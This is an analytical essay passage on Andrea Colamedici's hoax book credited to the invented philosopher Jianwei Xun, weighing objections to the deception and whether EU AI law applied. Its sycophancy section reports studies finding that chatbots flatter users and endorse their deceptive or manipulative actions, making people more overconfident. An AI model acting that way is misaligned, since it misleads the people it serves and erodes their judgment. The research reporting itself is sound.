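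Cooley would probably say that these questions get too much attention. She thinks anxiety about authorship depends on the kind of text. Hardly anyone minded when Google began putting AI summaries above its search results, because readers had never expected a named person behind those. They do expect one behind a book, although "Spielberg", "Austen" and "Nintendo" all serve as authors' names and represent very different amounts of collective labour. She is sympathetic to Colamedici's method and compares it to that of the writer Steven Johnson, who uses Google's NotebookLM to explore his research material but not to write for him. She quotes Colamedici's warning, from his WIRED interview, against treating AI as "some sort of oracle", and concludes that people should not grant AI the authority to author. She considers how communities are informed a more urgent question than who is speaking.

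She is right that solitary authorship was always partly a fiction. But she also notes, following Foucault, that an author's name settles who is responsible for a text, which is a good reason to care about Xun. Somebody has to answer for the invented Berlin experiment, and Xun, as a device, can't. Colamedici does so in interviews, under his own name.

### Sycophancy and disagreement in experiments

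Colamedici told El Cronista that AI always agrees with the user, which exaggerates a real tendency. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the AI more. This supports his commercial explanation, since a company that gives people the answers they prefer will tend to flatter them.

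Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to contrastive use in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots that either validated their opinions or challenged them. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots, though, and considered them unbiased but the disagreeable ones highly biased.

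These results are encouraging for Colamedici up to a point. A chatbot that argues back affects people differently from one that agrees, and in the direction he would want. But people who become less certain aren't necessarily thinking better, since they can also lose confidence in a correct opinion. The participants also had only brief conversations about politics, whereas he spent a long time working on a manuscript. And because people enjoy agreement and distrust a chatbot that contradicts them, most users are unlikely to take up contrastive use on their own. This is a reasonable case for teaching it, as he does.

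Asking a model for criticism has a problem of its own that neither study addresses. A model that attacks an essay on request is still doing what the user wants. It may produce five objections whether the essay deserves five or none, and the user can keep the ones that are easy to answer and drop the rest. Using two models only partly helps, because both have learned from much the same texts and can share blind spots. The author still has to judge which objections are good.

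### Whether AI can write a book

In early 2026 Colamedici told El Cronista that AI is useful as a critic but produces nonsense if you try to write a book with it. The second claim was already doubtful as a general statement about AI writing.

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared writers with graduate training with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both sides wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers compared the passages without knowing which were which. When the models worked from ordinary prompts, expert readers strongly preferred the humans' writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality (1 would mean no preference). The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts preferred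 the AI's writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87.

The first result fits Colamedici's low opinion of what people get by just asking a chatbot to write, but the second doesn't, and companies have released much stronger models since. A 450-word passage is much easier to write than a book, which has to sustain an argument over many chapters, so the study can't show that AI writes good books. It does show that AI can write something better than "nonsense".

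Colamedici doesn't need the claim. His better argument is that a person who lets the machine do all the thinking gets no practice in it, which would be just as true if the machine's book were excellent. Good AI writing makes his warning more pressing, because students have less reason to do the work themselves when AI can produce good text for them.

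## Objections to the deception and Colamedici's replies

A good defence of Colamedici's writing method does not justify the invented philosopher. Capra lists what readers and journalists called the book after the disclosure, from "the scam of the year" to a milestone in the history of AI and human creativity. Critics had four main objections: that Colamedici confessed only because a journalist caught him, planted false evidence, abused people's trust to sell books, and broke European law.

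### Whether he was caught

According to La Nación, Sabina Minardi of L'Espresso tried to interview Xun and ended up dealing with his supposed translator, who felt cornered and confessed. The Beyond Real Time blog post *Orwell, Borges & AI* (2025) quotes a similar report from WIRED, in which one of the magazine's editors "tried and failed to interview him".

Colamedici denies that anyone caught him. He told the technology site Decrypt that the disclosure was "predetermined". After interviewing him, El Cronista reported that he had scheduled it himself, that Minardi had been involved since late December, and that many people abroad never understood this.

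The dispute matters because Colamedici calls the affair an experiment. If he would have kept presenting Xun as a real person for as long as nobody noticed, "experiment" looks like an excuse he came up with afterwards.

The best evidence that Colamedici meant to confess at some point is the book's Berlin chapter, which ends with the researchers revealing their hoax at a public event. If the first Italian edition had the same ending as the English one, he had published the outline of a confession before anybody suspected him, though the outline doesn't give a date.

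The interview in Le Grand Continent proves only that Colamedici knew about the exposure a few days in advance. It appeared on 4 April, the day of L'Espresso's report, and the journal says that it revealed Xun's identity itself. Somebody had to prepare the questions and answers beforehand, so the exposure can't have taken Colamedici by surprise that morning. But if he had learned that L'Espresso was about to expose him, he might well have arranged to tell his own version elsewhere on the same day. Le Grand Continent had a reason to cooperate too, since it had just printed an essay by Xun.

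L'Espresso was also remarkably kind to Colamedici after exposing him. Its director, Emilio Carelli, wrote in an opinion piece quoted by Limón that the "successful experiment" showed people can use AI to learn to think. This praise is consistent with an agreement between the magazine and Colamedici, though Carelli may simply have liked the book.

On the other side, neither EFE nor Limón mentions an arrangement when relaying Minardi's story of her investigation. El Cronista's sentence about December doesn't quote her. Tlon credits L'Espresso with the revelation and doesn't mention a schedule, although a planned ending would suit its description of the book as a performance. When El País asked Tlon for an explanation, the publisher emailed a promise to respond "as soon as possible", which is odd if it had supposedly had since December to prepare an answer.

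Laura Ruggeri, a writer in Hong Kong, had publicly voiced her doubts in February. Whatever Colamedici planned, by then he risked someone else exposing the hoax before he did.

Both versions could be partly true. The book's preview came out in early December, so Minardi could have become suspicious that month, confronted Colamedici, and agreed to hold the story until spring. This is a guess, and a few dated messages between them would settle it. If it's right, L'Espresso's readers also have a complaint, because the magazine kept the truth from them for three months.

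The planned disclosure is also a weaker defence than Colamedici seems to think. If he knew in December that he would reveal everything in April, he let people vouch for Xun in the meantime knowing they would soon look foolish. MOW, which defended him, wrote that the publishers he offered the book to knew about the plan, but it did not name them. The critics and conference speakers presumably did not know about it.

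### False evidence and deliberate clues

Colamedici's statement to El Cronista that he "invented no story" for Xun is wrong, because Xun had a published life story, though a thin one. Xun's website and his Academia.edu and Wikipedia pages supported it, and Doppiozero ran Cimatti's review with a picture captioned "Jianwei Xun". Somebody also answered Le Figaro's questions in Xun's name.

The Berlin chapter is more serious than any of this because it involves a real institution. A reader who believed Xun's account would have thought that researchers at the Freie Universität Berlin had spent six months deceiving critics and the public.

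Colamedici has said he left clues on purpose. Some oddities in the book do look intentional, such as the series name, Hrönir, which comes from Borges. A suspicious reader could also have asked the Freie Universität about its study, looked for the English original, or checked whether Xun had studied in Dublin.

But a forger who wanted nobody to notice would leave the same gaps. A gap is a clue only if someone planted it, and a forger can claim afterward to have planted any mistake. Colamedici could have shown that he planted these by giving a notary a dated list of them in January.

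Cimatti's review comes closest to testing whether the clues could expose the deception. He followed up the strongest clue in the book, the Berlin experiment, and still believed in Xun. He can't be blamed much for this, since Colamedici had not only planted the clue but also supplied Xun's website and profile. Ruggeri later questioned Xun in public, as the clues were supposed to make people do, but Xun continued to circulate as a real author for several more weeks.

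The clues work well enough as a literary game, since part of the pleasure of reading Borges is going back and seeing what one missed. They are much less convincing as a defence against the charge of fabrication, because very few readers in February knew there was a game.

### Trust and sales

Simone Pollo, a moral philosopher at Sapienza University in Rome, published one of the harshest criticisms on Facebook five days after the disclosure. He called the affair "intellectually wretched and morally deplorable". He argued that an intellectual imposture has value if it unmasks and criticises some power, and he thinks this one didn't. He recommended defending the places and ways of thinking that really practise trust and truthfulness. In an earlier exchange about plagiarism and copyright, he wrote that attaching ideas to their authors helps guarantee that people mean what they write.

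Giorgiomaria Cornelio, the young Tlon author involved in the project, answered Pollo the same day in Nazione Indiana's *Xun, Simone Pollo e l’Accademia come pratica reazionaria* (2025). He called Pollo's attitude reactionary and paternalistic because it judges a project by its morals and ignores what it makes possible. Cornelio argued that a work can inhabit a deception to turn it into a "burn", a shock that makes people reflect. He added that academics' talk of purity is hollow because they quietly use AI in a great many papers. He described the philosopher of the present as a kind of magician who changes reality by telling stories about it, and said people should learn to recognise and handle such phantoms instead of refusing them.

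A commenter, Ornella Tajani, asked which power the book had unmasked. It seemed to her that the power of AI was being used mainly to sell. Cornelio replied that she and Pollo had a Manichaean and moralistic idea of criticism, and that a work like Xun also functions when it manipulates and uses the strategies of power.

This reply explains how a hoax might criticise power but doesn't name the power. Nobody learned anything about Trump or Musk, the obvious candidates given the book's subtitle, from the fact that Xun was fictional. AI companies are also poor candidates, since the affair was good publicity for what their products can do. Cornelio's best answer is the cultural press, because the hoax exposed that it had praised and interviewed a philosopher it had never met. Yet the press had relied on the word of the publisher, who was Colamedici himself. He exposed a publisher's power over reviewers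 by using that power, so the hoax is an odd example of attacking power from below.

Cornelio's point about academic papers is a fair charge of hypocrisy against some academics, but it doesn't help Colamedici much because hardly anyone defends those papers.

The clearest damage was at El País, which removed its article of 26 March. The article had also covered a real panel discussion and a real study of content moderation, so readers lost some accurate reporting along with the material on Xun. A correction might have been enough. The newspaper was harmed by an experiment it had not agreed to join, though one withdrawn article is not a disaster for public trust, and nobody has measured any wider effect.

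Colamedici had expected some of these objections. He told La Nación that he had thought for a long time about whether the project was legitimate, and that he saw it as an artistic and philosophical intervention in a long tradition. He told El Cronista that he got a little scared when it became so big, because people might expect too much of a phantom author and he didn't want them to be painfully disillusioned. According to Language Log, El País also reported him as saying that he had not intended to deceive anyone. That can't be literally true, because he signed a translator's note for a book he had not translated, but he may have meant that he intended no harm.

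Colamedici told La Nación that he had no particular commercial desire, and the tiny first printing supports this claim. Jonathan Zittrain, an internet law scholar at Harvard who directs the Berkman Klein Center, described the book as "a piece of performance art, or simply marketing, that involved using a pen name" (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). MOW thought that it might be marketing and that there would be nothing wrong with that. Colamedici probably had both motives, since publishers generally hope to sell their books. A commercial motive wouldn't weaken his arguments, but it gives readers a reason to want more than his word that he also had a nobler one.

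The Luther Blissett hoaxes are a famous Italian example of the tradition Colamedici invokes. The University of Bologna's *On writing, publishing and media* (2025) describes one of the best known. In October 1995, somebody phoned the Bologna newspaper Il Resto del Carlino and claimed to have seen the model Naomi Campbell slip into a plastic surgery clinic. The newspaper printed the story without checking it, and Luther Blissett claimed the hoax the next day. Wu Ming 4, a member of the successor group Wu Ming, says that what mattered was being "forgers who admitted it, and who explained how the hoaxes were built".

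Eleven weeks is much longer than one day, but Luther Blissett also kept up a hoax about satanic rites near Viterbo for around a year. How fully a hoaxer explains the deception is a better test than how long it lasted. Colamedici has described at length how he wrote the book. In the interviews with La Nación and El Cronista, he explains much less about how he got people to believe in Xun, such as who made the Wikipedia page or who replied to Le Figaro. Those details would help an editor recognise the next invented philosopher. Luther Blissett also had no book to sell to the people it had fooled in the Campbell case, and Wu Ming lets readers download its books for free.

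Wu Ming 4 agrees with Colamedici that debunking isn't enough and people need better stories. But he thinks hoaxes belonged to an earlier phase, when communication was still mostly one-way and hoaxers could fool the media with a made-up story and then expose it. He now wants to compete with conspiracy theories by writing novels, which readers know are fiction.

### The invented Chinese identity

Readers of Language Log disagreed about whether Xun was anything worse than a pen name. One pointed out that Lewis Carroll and Mark Twain didn't exist either. Another brought up Carmen Mola, a Spanish crime writer who turned out to be three men when they went to collect a literary prize in 2021. Philip Anderson accepted most pen names but objected to those that falsely suggest a minority heritage, because people from that minority tend to feel exploited. He also thought that a made-up author matters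 more for a work that claims to be true than for fiction.

Colamedici replied in La Nación that he had considered what it meant to give a fictitious person a specific cultural identity, and had tried to avoid stereotypes by making Xun an intercultural, hybrid figure who reflects the complexity of identities today. This answer is more thoughtful than the one he later gave El Cronista, that Xun was only a name and an empty container. It also contradicts the later answer, because an empty container would have no hybrid identity.

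Good intentions did not prevent stereotyping either. Cimatti based his ideas about the candour of Eastern thinkers on Xun's supposed birthplace. The MOW reviewer who believed Xun was real also drew conclusions from it, writing that tracing the book's influences gives thought a "geopolitical" dimension in which China has a fundamental role. Colamedici could reply, with some justification, that this is exactly the projection he wanted to reveal, but he chose the label that encouraged it.

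The choice of Hong Kong raises a further problem. Since the national security law of 2020, people there have taken real risks by writing about political power and propaganda. An Italian publisher who wanted a Hong Kong philosopher on that subject could have looked for one instead of inventing one.

### Whether the book broke EU law

Limón wrote that Colamedici violated EU law by not disclosing his use of AI, and that the AI Act treats unlabelled AI text as a serious violation. Language Log quoted the claim in May, and Victor Mair added in the comments that the EU was right to restrict such systems. In October, Cooley wrote that the book "apparently violated European AI laws" and contrasted this with how Trump and Musk had so far survived legal challenges.

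The claim is wrong, at least for the period when the public believed Xun was real. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system professionally to disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. An essay on Trump, Musk and propaganda would probably qualify, but Tlon had no such duty in January 2025. Although the Act entered into force in August 2024, Article 50 has applied only since 2 August 2026, sixteen months after the deception was disclosed.

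Later amendments don't change this. The changes to Article 50 in the European Commission's November 2025 proposal mainly concerned a different duty, which requires AI developers to mark their systems' output in a form machines can detect. The proposal would have given some developers more time to comply, but it would not have applied the disclosure rule to a book already published.

Some parts of the Act, including its ban on certain manipulative AI systems, began to apply on 2 February 2025, while Xun's book was on sale. The ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In this case a person, not an AI system, deceived readers with a false biography, and significant harm would be hard to find.

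The book would probably have been legal even if Tlon had released it in September 2026. Article 50(4) exempts text that "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" when a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Colamedici describes himself in the English edition's postscript as "critical interlocutor, editor, and conceptual director", and Tlon published the book under its own name. A lawyer might argue that a publisher who hides behind an invented author is evading responsibility, but the exception does not require the name on the cover to be real.

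Colamedici has a good answer to this objection. The way the error spread also gives his thesis a little support, because a respected newspaper confidently misstated the law, and a university blog and an essayist repeated the mistake.

Consumer law would be a more promising basis for a complaint, since EU rules forbid traders to mislead buyers about a product in ways that affect their decision to buy. The case would still be difficult, because pen names are legal and common, and a buyer would have to show that the false biography, rather than the title or the reviews, was likely to influence the purchase.
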